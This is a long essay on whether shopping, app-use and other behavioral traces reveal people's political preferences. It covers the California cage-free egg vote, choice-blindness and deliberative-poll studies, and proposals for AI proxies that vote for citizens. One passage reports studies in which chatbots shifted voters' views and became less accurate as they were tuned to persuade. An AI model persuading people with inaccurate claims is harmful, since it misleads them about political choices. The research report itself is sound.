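Woolley first estimated the private value from sales in 1,009 ZIP codes, using a version of the noisy-choice rule. He divided the effect of a cage-free label on sales by the effect of a one-dollar change in price. In the median ZIP code, the label was worth $0.11 a dozen, while cage-free eggs cost an average of $1.06 more. Lusk (2018) found a similar pattern in a national survey with simulated purchases. Half the consumers would pay no more than $0.30 extra per dozen, but a minority would pay much more, which raised the average to $1.16.

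With Woolley's average figures, the ban would cost someone who buys caged eggs about $23 a year. She would pay $1.06 more per dozen and get $0.11 of private value in return, so she would lose $0.95 per dozen. She would eat about 24 dozen a year instead of 25.

Woolley then compared this loss with the vote in 19,061 precincts. To isolate the people who bought caged eggs, he assumed that everybody else had voted for the ban. A direct comparison showed almost no relationship between cost and support. But people who care about animals may live in places where cage-free eggs are expensive, which would hide the effect of price. Woolley therefore used price differences that came from how many cage-free eggs a supermarket chain stocked in its other stores, which he assumed were unrelated to local opinion about hens. By this method, each extra dollar of yearly cost reduced the odds of a "yes" vote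 by 6% to 7%.

This response to cost lets him convert votes into dollars. For each precinct, he calculated the yearly loss at which exactly half of the caged-egg buyers would support the ban. If the median voter accepts a loss of $17 for the sake of the hens, she must value the collective result at that amount. Her private value is about $2.60 a year (24 dozen eggs at $0.11 a dozen), which brings the total to about $20. Her purchases can't show the collective value, which is over 85% of that total.

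Even before we subtract any private value, the $20 is still less than the roughly $26 the ban would add to her costs. On these figures, the typical buyer of caged eggs voted against the ban. Woolley estimates that about 47% of caged-egg buyers voted for it, so many of these buyers, though probably not most, voted against what they bought. The ban passed because those who voted for it joined the people who already bought other eggs.

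Some of Woolley's assumptions are doubtful. He attributes the whole vote to eggs, although some people may have voted for the sake of pigs and calves. His main estimate also assumes that voters expected to pay the local cage-free price, which was about 30% higher than the price of caged eggs. The official voter guide warned that prices were likely to rise, but Vukina (2022), in *Cost of Animal Welfare Regulation, Ballot Initiatives, and the Vote-Buy Gap*, reports a forecast that the ban would make the cheapest eggs 65% more expensive. If voters expected a 30% increase, their votes don't show that they would have accepted a 65% increase.

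Woolley's model implies that 64% of Californians valued the ban at more than it would cost them, close to the 63% who voted for it. He considers this an independent check on the model, but it seems a weak one, because he fitted the model to precinct results that add up to nearly the same statewide vote.

### An experiment with cookies

Statewide data can't show how an individual person both shopped and voted. In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) observed both in a laboratory, with real food and real money. Each participant could buy a cookie made with caged eggs, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. Participants then voted in groups on whether to ban the caged-egg cookie. If the ban passed, everyone in the group had to choose again from the remaining options.

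In the basic version of the experiment, about 80% of the people who had chosen a snack with caged eggs voted to ban such snacks. The gap between voting and buying therefore can't come only from vegans and others who vote but never buy eggs.

One possible explanation, and the one ordinary people give most often, is that shoppers don't know what they are buying. Lusk's *Why don't people vote like they shop?* describes a survey that asked Americans about California's 2008 vote. Of those who gave a clear answer, 59% thought shoppers lacked information, 29% mentioned price, and 17% said people follow their conscience when they vote and think of themselves when they shop. Hardly anyone mentioned that one purchase makes little difference to the hens.

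Paul and colleagues tested the first explanation by telling some participants clearly which eggs were in each cookie, and found qualified support for it. But Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* that the share of people who voted for the ban was still 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the market share of cage-free snacks. Ignorance apparently explains at most part of the gap.

The researchers also varied group size, from about five people to about fifty. If people vote for a ban because it changes more purchases than their own, the gap should be larger in large groups, but it was larger in small ones. This counts against the model of Vukina and colleagues, though perhaps not by much. A ban on a few dozen cookies does very little for hens, so participants may not have thought either group was large enough to matter.

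Depending on the version of the experiment, between 22% and 43% of the people who had bought cookies bought none after the ban. Some of them had presumably voted for the ban. Paul and colleagues were left with the possibility that people have different preferences when they vote and when they shop. This is close to Sagoff's view, but the experiment supports it only by failing to confirm the alternatives, and almost any mismatch between votes and purchases would fit that explanation.

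People don't always vote against what they buy. Vukina and colleagues cite a Swedish survey in which people's wish to avoid genetically modified food matched their support for banning it. In a later survey on the subject, most respondents gave consistent answers about shopping and voting, but people with low incomes supported regulation more than their willingness to pay would suggest. Someone who can't afford to pay extra to avoid a product may still think it should be illegal.

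### Apps that users would pay to ban

Social media is a similar case, with viewing time as the trace. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked the students how much money they would want for giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and what it would be worth to them if all participants at their university gave up the app together. The researchers drew an offer at random and made it only to students whose answers implied that they would accept, so the students had no reason to exaggerate.

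| Average value of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user wants for quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user wants if the others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount a user would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| The same, including people who don't use the app | $43 | $9 |

The average user would pay to get rid of TikTok for the whole campus, herself included, although we would conclude from the first row alone that it makes its users much better off. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do but would prefer that it didn't exist. The main reason students gave for staying was fear of missing out.

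Suppose a student's well-being is 10 if nobody uses the app, 7 if everybody does, and 4 if everybody but her does. If everybody else uses it, she will too, because 7 is more than 4, but she will vote to ban it, because 10 is more than 7. This can happen even with perfect self-control. Her complete viewing history would show a platform only that she prefers using the app to being the only one who doesn't.

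The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having the app on campus, compared with 46% of Instagram users. But when asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57% of Instagram users. The students may have thought differently about losing an app for four weeks than about losing it forever. College students are also unusually heavy users, and their friends are often on the same campus. Only 5% preferred a world without a maps app, which has no social side.

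Caged eggs are not quite a trap in this sense, because Marta's neighbors don't make them more attractive to her by buying them. But in both cases, no single person can bring about the outcome she wants by changing her own behavior.

### Voting as self-expression

A more skeptical explanation is that people vote for a ban because it feels good and costs them almost nothing. The political theorists Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky developed this idea of expressive voting in the 1990s. Let p be the chance that Marta's vote decides the result, B what the ban is worth to her, C what it costs her, and e the satisfaction of voting "yes" whether or not the ban passes. Her gain from voting "yes" instead of "no" is

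p × (B − C) + e.

If p is one in a million and e is worth one cent, she votes for the ban even if it would cost her almost $10,000 more than it is worth to her. We can then learn very little about B and C from her vote. But if e is zero, she votes for the ban only when B is greater than C, however small p is. So a tiny chance of deciding an election makes votes misleading only if people also enjoy voting a certain way.

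Woolley acknowledges that if voters did get such satisfaction, his $17 is only an upper limit on what the hens' welfare was worth to them. But his results suggest that expression can't fully explain the vote. Support was lower where the ban would cost more, and people who vote only to feel good have no obvious reason to consider local egg prices.

The cookie experiment also fits poorly with the expressive explanation. In a group of five, if each of the other four is equally likely to vote either way, a participant's vote decides the result three times in eight. With 51 voters, it does so about one time in nine. Under the expressive explanation, expressive voting should be more common in the larger groups, yet the gap was larger in the small ones. But one in nine is still a far higher chance than in a state election, so the experiment can't rule out that many Californians voted expressively.

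Even if they did, their votes may have been sincere moral judgments. A voter among millions comes closer to Rawls's disinterested judge than a shopper who has to pay at once. But because a single vote will almost certainly change nothing, the voter has little reason to find out how the hens live or what the eggs will cost, as Rawls's judge would have to.

### What to infer from a box of eggs

If Sagoff is right, Marta's receipts show what she wants for herself, while her view of the ban concerns a different question. A model might still find a correlation between the two, but only with data from people who had stated their views or voted. Sagoff would also object to adding Woolley's $17 to Marta's private value, because putting a dollar figure on her belief about the hens means treating it as another thing she wants to buy.

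If Marta has one set of preferences, her purchases are evidence of how she would vote, but buying free-range eggs is stronger evidence than buying caged ones. When she pays extra for free-range eggs, she may well care enough about hens to support a ban, unless she buys them for the taste or dislikes bans in general. When she buys caged eggs, an observer learns only that one hen's welfare wasn't worth the difference in price to her. Under the assumptions in the table of California votes, knowing that someone bought caged eggs lowers the probability that they supported the ban from 63% to between 47% and 57%. Buying caged eggs and voting to ban them is also not a contradiction for an economist to correct, since a box of eggs and a law are different options, not the same option described in two ways.

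On the expressive view, we should trust Marta's vote less, but this doesn't make her purchases a better record of her political judgment. Someone can refuse to pay the extra euro and still have good reasons to think the law should require everyone to pay it. Her purchases may be a better guide to how much of her own money she would give up for the hens, which would matter to a company deciding which eggs to stock.

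Economists prefer to explain both choices by one set of preferences. That seems reasonable for California and for TikTok, where people clearly gain something from acting together that they can't get alone. The cookie experiment is the best evidence that this explanation is incomplete. A supermarket could test the explanation on Marta by offering a pledge that obliges her to pay more for free-range eggs only if most of its other customers sign too. If she signed, her earlier purchases would reflect how little she could achieve alone. If she refused and still voted for the ban, she might be judging as a citizen or merely enjoying the vote, and someone would have to talk with her to find out which.

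## How reliable considered judgments are

Suppose someone talks with Marta about the egg ban. She reads about the cages, works out what the ban would cost her, listens to a farmer, and decides that the law should pass. A defender of behavioral traces could reply that this changes little, because her new view is a fact about her mind, just as her receipts are facts about her shopping. In 1740 the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Concluding that the ban is right because Marta thinks so needs as much explanation as concluding it from her receipts.

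Marta's judgment doesn't prove what ought to happen, because people can be mistaken, as Gabriel pointed out. But it is a claim about the ban, so reasons about what ought to happen can correct it. If she learned that hens die sooner in crowded barns than in cages, she would have a reason to withdraw her judgment. If a neighbor objects that poor families will pay the most, she can answer him or admit that he has a point. She may regret a purchase, but a purchase isn't a claim he could refute.

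The philosopher Richard Moran describes a related difference in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). When Marta asks herself whether she thinks the ban is right, she normally thinks about hens and prices, not about evidence of her own views, and in reaching an answer she makes up her mind. An observer with her receipts can only predict what she will decide.

This reply assumes that Marta recognizes her own views, that she can tell good reasons for them from bad ones, and that thinking longer makes her views better or at least steadier. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have tested these assumptions, with mixed results.

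### Informed preferences and ideal advisers

Some theorists avoid relying on anyone's actual reflection. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. A person's manifest preferences are those her behavior shows, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the best state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi wanted social policy to satisfy true preferences, except for antisocial ones such as sadism and envy. He justified the exception by appealing to benevolence, so even he didn't think that information and care were enough to make a preference count.

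Perfect information might also change what a person has reason to want, as in Thoma's example of losing all desire to read. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed a version that avoids this problem, based on what a fully informed Marta would want the actual Marta to want. The fully informed Marta has no use for a library herself, but she can still want the actual Marta to visit one.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised several objections to such accounts in the 1990s. To compare a life in a remote village with a life in a city, the adviser would have to experience both. But part of the experience of spending a whole life in the village is never having known anything else, and an adviser who has lived both lives can't have that experience. If she lives them one after the other, her verdict may depend on the order. She might also look down on Marta's actual life, and it isn't clear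 why Marta should accept her standards.

Using an ideal adviser is also difficult for a machine because nobody can ask the adviser anything. If a company predicts that a fully informed Marta would oppose the ban, and Marta says she supports it, the company can always say she lacks information. A considered judgment is less perfect, but a real person makes it and can report it.

Many researchers hope that ordinary reflection at least moves people toward the ideal. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) assumes this about reconsidered choices, but acknowledges that it may be false. Suppose Marta learns how caged hens live but not what the ban would cost. She knows more than before, but her view may now be further from the one she would hold if she knew everything.

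### Quick answers to moral questions

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether people who work on moral problems for a living are less vulnerable to framing than the public. They studied 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields, using Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident.

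| First problem described in terms of | Philosophers who chose the risky program | Others who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 79% | 83% |
| Lives saved | 32% | 43% |

The framing effect was slightly, but not significantly, larger among philosophers. It was also no smaller among participants who had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were asked to consider both sides and other ways of describing the case. They typically spent 77 seconds on the first problem, compared with 45 for the rest. Knowing about framing effects beforehand, which 62% of philosophers said they did, didn't help them either.

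The order of the questions also mattered. In one scenario, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In another, someone can save the five by pushing a hiker into its path. Of the participants who read about the sidetrack first, 24% rated the two actions equally good or bad, compared with 45% of those who read about the hiker first. Philosophers were again about as susceptible as everyone else. Later studies have confirmed such effects, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

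Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about the principle that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect. The order of the scenarios made little difference to philosophers' agreement, which was 59% after one order and 62% after the other. But in an earlier study by the same researchers, order had changed philosophers' agreement by 16 percentage points. If the later result is right, people's views on general principles may be more stable than their verdicts on cases, which would be a problem for Rawls's plan to test principles against such verdicts.

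All of these were quick answers, even those from experts who had thought for a minute. Rawls's judge inquires into the facts of an actual conflict and hears from the people involved, while these participants considered an imaginary emergency alone. The study shows that telling people to reflect is not enough to remove a framing effect, but it didn't test what they would decide if they saw both descriptions side by side and discussed them with someone who disagreed.

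People can also answer the same question differently at different times. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in several ways, including their time on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Within two weeks, 404 people completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons each. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session.

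On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would do so about 34% of the time over three sessions and 38% over five. The answers to the hardest comparisons were therefore quite noisy, but far from random.

Some people also changed how they decided. One group of 147 gave steady answers but came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, which may be because they had worked out what mattered most to them or because they were tired. Another group of 153 changed both their answers and how much weight they seemed to give each fact. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's answers, one common type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steady one. Keswani and colleagues conclude that designers can't tell from a record of choices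 whether someone changed their mind for good reasons, and that they need to collect people's reasons too. The participants got no new information and had no discussion, so this study also measured quick answers.

People's quick answers about money tend to overstate what they would actually pay. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues compared hypothetical and actual payments in 28 studies and found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual of 1.35, with much higher ratios in a few cases. If Marta says she would pay €1.35 extra for free-range eggs, we might guess that she would really pay about €1.

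This bias is a problem for a supermarket forecasting sales, but less of one for someone who wants to know Marta's opinion of a law. Rawls didn't want the person judging to have money at stake. Sagoff would add that, when asked in a survey what the hens' welfare is worth to her, Marta may name a high figure simply to show that she supports the ban.

### Arguments for answers people never gave

People can defend views they never expressed, which weakens the idea that Marta's ability to defend her view distinguishes it from a receipt. Researchers at Lund University found this by secretly changing people's answers and asking them to explain the altered ones. People often don't notice the change, which the researchers call choice blindness. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) reversed two of each person's answers to a moral survey. They found that 69% of participants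 missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had written.

The group tried this on political opinions during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), participants rated 12 proposals that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. Meanwhile, the experimenter filled in a second form favoring the coalition the participant opposed, then stuck it over the participant's answers by sleight of hand. This changed an average of 6.8 answers per person across 113 people. The experimenter asked each person to explain roughly four of the changed answers, and participants corrected only 22% of these. When the experimenter then added up their scores, 92% of participants accepted a total that put them on the other side.

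Hall and colleagues write that as many as 48% of these people were willing to consider switching coalitions, but that figure includes about 18% who were undecided when they arrived. The stronger evidence is the 19% who went from a clear preference to none, and another 10% who moved from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other. Among 47 people with unaltered forms, voting intentions hardly changed.

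Misleading people about their own earlier answers can change their opinions for at least a week. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, used a tablet to collect 140 people's opinions on proposals such as returning control of schools from local to national government. The experimenter then went over four answers with each person. The software had moved two of them to the opposite side of the scale, and participants corrected about half of these changes. Some participants only had to confirm their answers, while others also had to explain them. A week later, both groups' opinions had shifted toward the false answers, but considerably more among those who had given explanations. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results.

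So giving reasons strengthened opinions that people had not held when they arrived. If Marta argues fluently for the ban, that doesn't prove she supported it before someone asked her to explain. But the researchers had altered answers that participants gave quickly, and participants then defended the altered answers without hearing the other side. Many may have had no firm opinion to begin with, as Converse would have expected. The experiments are better evidence against relying on judgments people form by explaining one side than against relying on those they form after facing real opposition.

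The results also vary. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), conducted in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions, and people were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. In two American experiments in *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of the changes in one and 41% in the other. One possible reason for the difference is that the first used a paper form and the second used a computer, which people know can malfunction. People apparently treat a convincing record of their answers as evidence of what they think. If a machine showed Marta a confident summary of her political views, she might come to agree with it for the same reason.

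### Giving people a chance to revise

Economists have shown people conflicts among their own decisions and let them choose what to change. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, began by showing 110 people, mostly students, six rules from the standard theory of choice. Under one rule, somebody who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from just A and B. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose between lotteries for them or to choose for themselves, with real money at stake. On average, about 85% let the rule choose. Only about 10% did so for rules designed to recommend the opposite, so most people weren't just accepting whatever rule they saw.

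The participants then made their own choices between lotteries, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. When the researchers pointed out these conflicts, people could change their lottery choices, give up the rule, do both, or change nothing. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of conflicts, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%.

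A machine that learned from the original choices would therefore have learned many that people regarded as mistakes once they saw the conflict, and a test like Ellis and Huang's would not have detected them. But the 37% is hard to interpret, because some people may not have understood the conflict, and others may have accepted a rule in general while wanting an exception. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) discusses the possibility that people break such rules on purpose and would stand by doing so, in which case the rules may be the wrong standard.

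Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online version that covered one of the rules. People who scored lower on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to change their choices to follow the rule, and those who did so decided very quickly. The rule may have seemed obviously right to them once they saw the conflict, or some of them may have deferred to it without much thought.

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 students at Cornell University to choose between hypothetical retirement investments. They then showed the students pairs of choices that conflicted and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two cases. Two to four weeks later, 237 of them came back and repeated the procedure. The table shows how often their choices conflicted, as a share of possible conflicts.

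| Type of conflict | First choices | End of second session |
|---|---|---|
| Different choices when only the description changed | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Choices that went in a circle | 38.1% | 5.3% |

The students might have changed their answers just because a researcher asked about them. To check this, Benjamin and colleagues also offered them revisions to choices that were already consistent. The students revised only 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent ones. But they didn't accept every rule of the standard theory. Their choices still depended on what might have happened instead, which the theory treats as irrelevant.

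The researchers estimate that reconsideration reduced the random error in students' choices by 70% but did not detectably change their average attitude to risk. First choices may therefore be good enough for estimating how cautious students are as a group, but someone managing one student's pension would do better to let that student reconsider their choices.

Both experiments measured revised choices, which take more thought than quick answers but fall short of considered judgments. People had time, a clear account of the conflict between their choices and a chance to correct it, but they mostly considered whether the choices were consistent. Marta could make all her choices consistent without hearing anything about hens, and someone who doesn't care about animals at all can be consistent too.

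### A weekend of deliberation

A deliberative poll comes much closer to Rawls's conditions. The organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. One such poll, "America in One Room", brought 523 registered American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019 (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*).

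The participants received arguments for and against 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned experts with opposing views. Nobody asked them to reach agreement, and they filled in the final questionnaire confidentially. A control group of 844 people who didn't take part was also surveyed. The researchers included discussion because earlier deliberative polls had found little or no change of opinion among people who received only information.

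Some of the changes were large. The share of Republicans who wanted the country to accept fewer refugees fell from 65% before the weekend to 34% afterwards. Republican support for a program that protects people who came to the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. Democrats moved about 40 percentage points against some of the most ambitious proposals for redistribution. The parties moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most, while the control group hardly changed. But neither party's average moved significantly on the Green New Deal, a plan for public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy.

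In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed the participants again ten months later. The table shows their average positions on the 26 most divisive proposals, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue area | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
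| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

Less than a third of the change on immigration remained, and almost none of the change on the economy did. The long-term effect on policy views seems to disappear after comparison with the control group.

The effect on voting looks more durable. A year after the weekend, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28.2 percentage points. In the control group, the gap was 3.8 points. Participants had been slightly more liberal than the control group from the start. But when the researchers used people's original views and characteristics to predict their votes, participants near the political middle still favored Biden more than predicted. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more engaged in politics. Participants followed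 the campaign more closely than the control group and knew more about politics ten months later. The weekend may have had a more lasting influence on how they made up their minds than on their opinions about particular policies.

Of these studies, only the deliberative poll measured something close to considered judgments, and most of the changes it produced didn't last. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for public consultation, whose purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. It matters more for a machine meant to act on one person's values for years. Suppose Marta supports the ban after a weekend of discussion and opposes it ten months later. Her earlier view is the better guide if she has simply forgotten what she learned about the hens, but not if she has since heard a good argument against the ban, so the machine would have to ask her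 what changed.

### Reflection with a chatbot

Weekends like this are too expensive to hold for every citizen and every law. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues ask whether automation could bring deliberation to many more people, using software that helps them discuss an issue with one another. Letting Marta discuss the ban with a chatbot would be cheaper still. The chatbot could explain the facts and raise objections for as long as she liked, but it would then be the moderator, the expert and the only other participant.

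Conversations with chatbots can change political views. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the main candidates in an election. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, voters who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points.

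*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which compared 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. In it, special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the right instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Adapting the arguments to each person had less effect. The most persuasive models supplied a lot of information, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

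These experiments measured quick answers after short conversations with an advocate, and a chatbot told to be fair might have less influence. Still, the chatbots persuaded people largely with facts and arguments, which a considered judgment also requires. If Marta changes her mind after such a conversation, she may have learned something important, or the chatbot may have left out something that would have changed her mind back. Her explanation may not show which happened, since the Swedish participants could explain answers they had never given.

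A designer could check for this the way an economist measures the effect of a default. Suppose he randomly assigns each person to one of two chatbots that make only accurate claims, one beginning with the hens and the other with food prices. If 70% of people support the ban after talking to the first and 45% after talking to the second, then the views of at least a quarter of them depend on which chatbot they talked to, and the conversation has acted as a frame. Support of 60% in both groups would be more reassuring, but effects in opposite directions could have canceled out, or both chatbots might have omitted the same important fact. To learn more, the designer could let each person talk to both chatbots and to someone who disagrees with her, and ask her again a few weeks later.

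## Whether a correct prediction may replace a person's own say

Suppose a model correctly predicts what Marta would think of the egg ban after reading about the cages, listening to farmers and arguing with her neighbors, and is also right about nearly everyone else. Parliament could then cancel the referendum and use the model's total. Some researchers think software of roughly this kind would make democracy more responsive. Others think people would lose something important even if every prediction were correct.

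### Software that votes for citizens

In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen a personal software delegate, which the citizen would train by answering surveys and sharing data. The delegates would negotiate laws with one another and approve them, so a country would need fewer politicians, or none. Lechterman explains the reasoning in *The Perfect Politician*. If we elect representatives only because millions of people can't meet to decide everything themselves, we no longer need representatives once software can decide for us. A delegate could also convey much more about what a citizen wants than a vote for a candidate does.

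Lechterman also discusses "data democracy", an idea from Jamie Susskind's book *Future Politics* (2018). The government would collect data from daily life, such as journeys, online purchases, searches and even metabolic rates, and combine them into a detailed picture of public opinion. Susskind imagines politicians using this picture when they make laws, but Lechterman points out that a computer could replace the politicians if their only job were to process preferences. Marta would have to answer questions to train Hidalgo's delegate, whereas in a data democracy her egg receipts could affect the law without anyone asking her.

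Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, imagines a phone that continually votes in its owner's name, based on her views. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from a book by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes how such a proxy might work. If Marta's voting history and her earlier conversations with the proxy clearly showed her position, it would vote without consulting her. Otherwise it would ask her. It could also predict her answers to test questions and let her correct them, which would show her how far to trust it. Ballots could then contain hundreds of questions and allow answers other than yes or no. Poorer people vote less often in many elections, and a proxy that everyone could use might reduce this inequality.

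The proposal looks better compared with what happens now. Marta doesn't study every bill. A member of parliament votes on most of them for her, and she may have chosen that member because of taxes. An accurate proxy could well represent her views on hens better than that member does. Many people find the idea attractive. In a 2021 survey that Lechterman cites, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, although only 31% of British respondents did.

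### Modelled democracy

Even a perfect proxy would repeat Marta's factual mistakes. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) proposes counting the votes people would cast if they were informed. Its method builds on work by the political scientist Scott Althaus and uses what people say rather than their behavioral traces.

Each voter would give a long interview instead of casting a ballot. She would state her political preferences, take a short quiz on politics, and give background details such as her age, income, education and party. A statistician would then use logistic regression, the method that turned Facebook Likes into probabilities, to estimate how support for a proposal varies with quiz scores among people of similar background. A computer would set everyone's quiz score to the maximum, leave their other data unchanged, and average the resulting probabilities of support.

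Suppose that, for people with Marta's background, the estimated formula is

P(supports the ban) = 1 / [1 + exp(0.8 − 0.3 × quiz score)].

If Marta answers two of six questions correctly, the formula gives 45%. With a perfect score, it gives 73%. She therefore adds 0.73 to the total for the ban and 0.27 to the total against it. A neighbor with the same background and the opposite opinion adds the same amounts. Marta's stated opinion affects the result only by slightly changing the formula.

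Ahlstrom-Vij tried the method on the 2017 British Election Study, which surveyed 2,194 people and included six knowledge questions. The method raised support for remaining in the European Union from 49.4% of respondents to an estimated 54.5%. Remain received 48.1% in the referendum, so a shift of that size would have reversed the result. But the estimate depended on which facts about people the model held fixed. It was 55.7% without party and union membership, and 51.9% when the model also included a measure of authoritarian attitudes. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging several reasonable models. In a close referendum, the people who choose those models could then determine the result.

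Other researchers have simulated past elections with informed voters. The winner would probably have changed in two of six Swedish elections and one of six Canadian ones, but in none of six American presidential elections. Ahlstrom-Vij expects larger effects over time, because parties would adapt their programs to informed preferences. He presents his proposal as worth investigating, not as ready for use.

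The method still lets everyone take part, but it can make a person's vote count against the side she supports. Suppose 300 voters have the same background and differ only in their quiz scores. The table shows how many support the ban before and after six people with the lowest score switch to supporting it.

| | Supporters before | Supporters after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 voters with a score of 0 | 40 | 46 |
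| 100 voters with a score of 3 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 voters with a score of 6 | 60 | 60 |
| Ordinary count | 150 | 156 |
| Modelled count, with everyone's score set to 6 | 180 | 177 |

With six more supporters, the ban gets three fewer votes in the modelled count. When more of the least informed people support it, the link between knowledge and support looks weaker, so the model predicts less support from an informed public. A voter who expects to fail the quiz would therefore do better to vote against what she wants. The statistician could avoid this by estimating support separately for each score, but then only the people with perfect scores would affect the result in this example, which is hard to distinguish from letting experts decide. Ahlstrom-Vij denies that his proposal amounts to rule by the knowledgeable, because the model compares people of similar background and doesn't simply adopt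 the views of the best informed.

The model also treats a difference between people as if it were the effect of learning. People who can name foreign leaders may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure. For example, they may trust the government more and support the ban for that reason. Teaching Marta the names would then leave her view unchanged. The philosopher David Estlund raised a similar objection to estimates based on education, and Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that the general worry is justified. A deliberative poll avoids this problem because the organizers observe what happens when people receive information, but Ahlstrom-Vij objects that a weekend is too short for anyone to become well informed.

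He defends the approach by arguing, much as Harsanyi did, that informed preferences are our real ones. Suppose a voter chooses a policy that reduces immigration because he wrongly believes it will help the economy. Once he learns the truth, he regrets his vote in a way he wouldn't regret a stranger's, and he would deny that the policy was what he really wanted. This argument is convincing for someone who has discovered his own mistake, but voters in a modelled election haven't discovered theirs, so there is no regret to appeal to.

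### What a vote does besides convey a preference

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, assume for the sake of argument that AI proxies work well. They grant that such proxies might represent people more faithfully than politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running. But they list several reasons to value democracy, and accurate proxies would address only some of them.

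One objection is that a correct prediction doesn't authorize anyone to act. Citizens give officials the right to use power on their behalf and can take it back, and knowing that they would have given it is not the same as their giving it. If a supermarket knows for certain that Marta would have bought a box of eggs, it still can't charge her for one she never ordered. The objection is much weaker if she appoints the proxy herself and can dismiss it at any time, as she could a lawyer, but it keeps some force if the proxy casts hundreds of votes a year that she never looks at.

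People also need to be able to contest the result. Lazar and Manuali stress that those who lose a vote need a reason to accept it, and that a majority vote is simple enough for them to see why they lost. Suppose the ban passes by 51% to 49%, and a farmer who will lose his business doubts the count. Officials can recount paper ballots in front of him, but if they have only predictions, they can only run the same model again, which won't convince anyone who distrusted it the first time. Marta may also complain that the model has recorded her on the wrong side. Officials must then either change her entry, which admits that her word outranks the prediction, or refuse and tell her that she is wrong about her own opinion.

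Voting and the debate before it also give people a chance to form a view. Lazar and Manuali object that proxies extrapolate from preferences people already have. Asking people again from time to time would help, but they would still miss the experience of changing their minds by talking with someone who disagrees. Schneier and Sanders similarly warn in the AI Frontiers article that citizens who let their proxies argue and then read the result may lose their own convictions, or come to accept the proxy's account of them. The Swedish experiments with altered answers suggest that the second danger is real.

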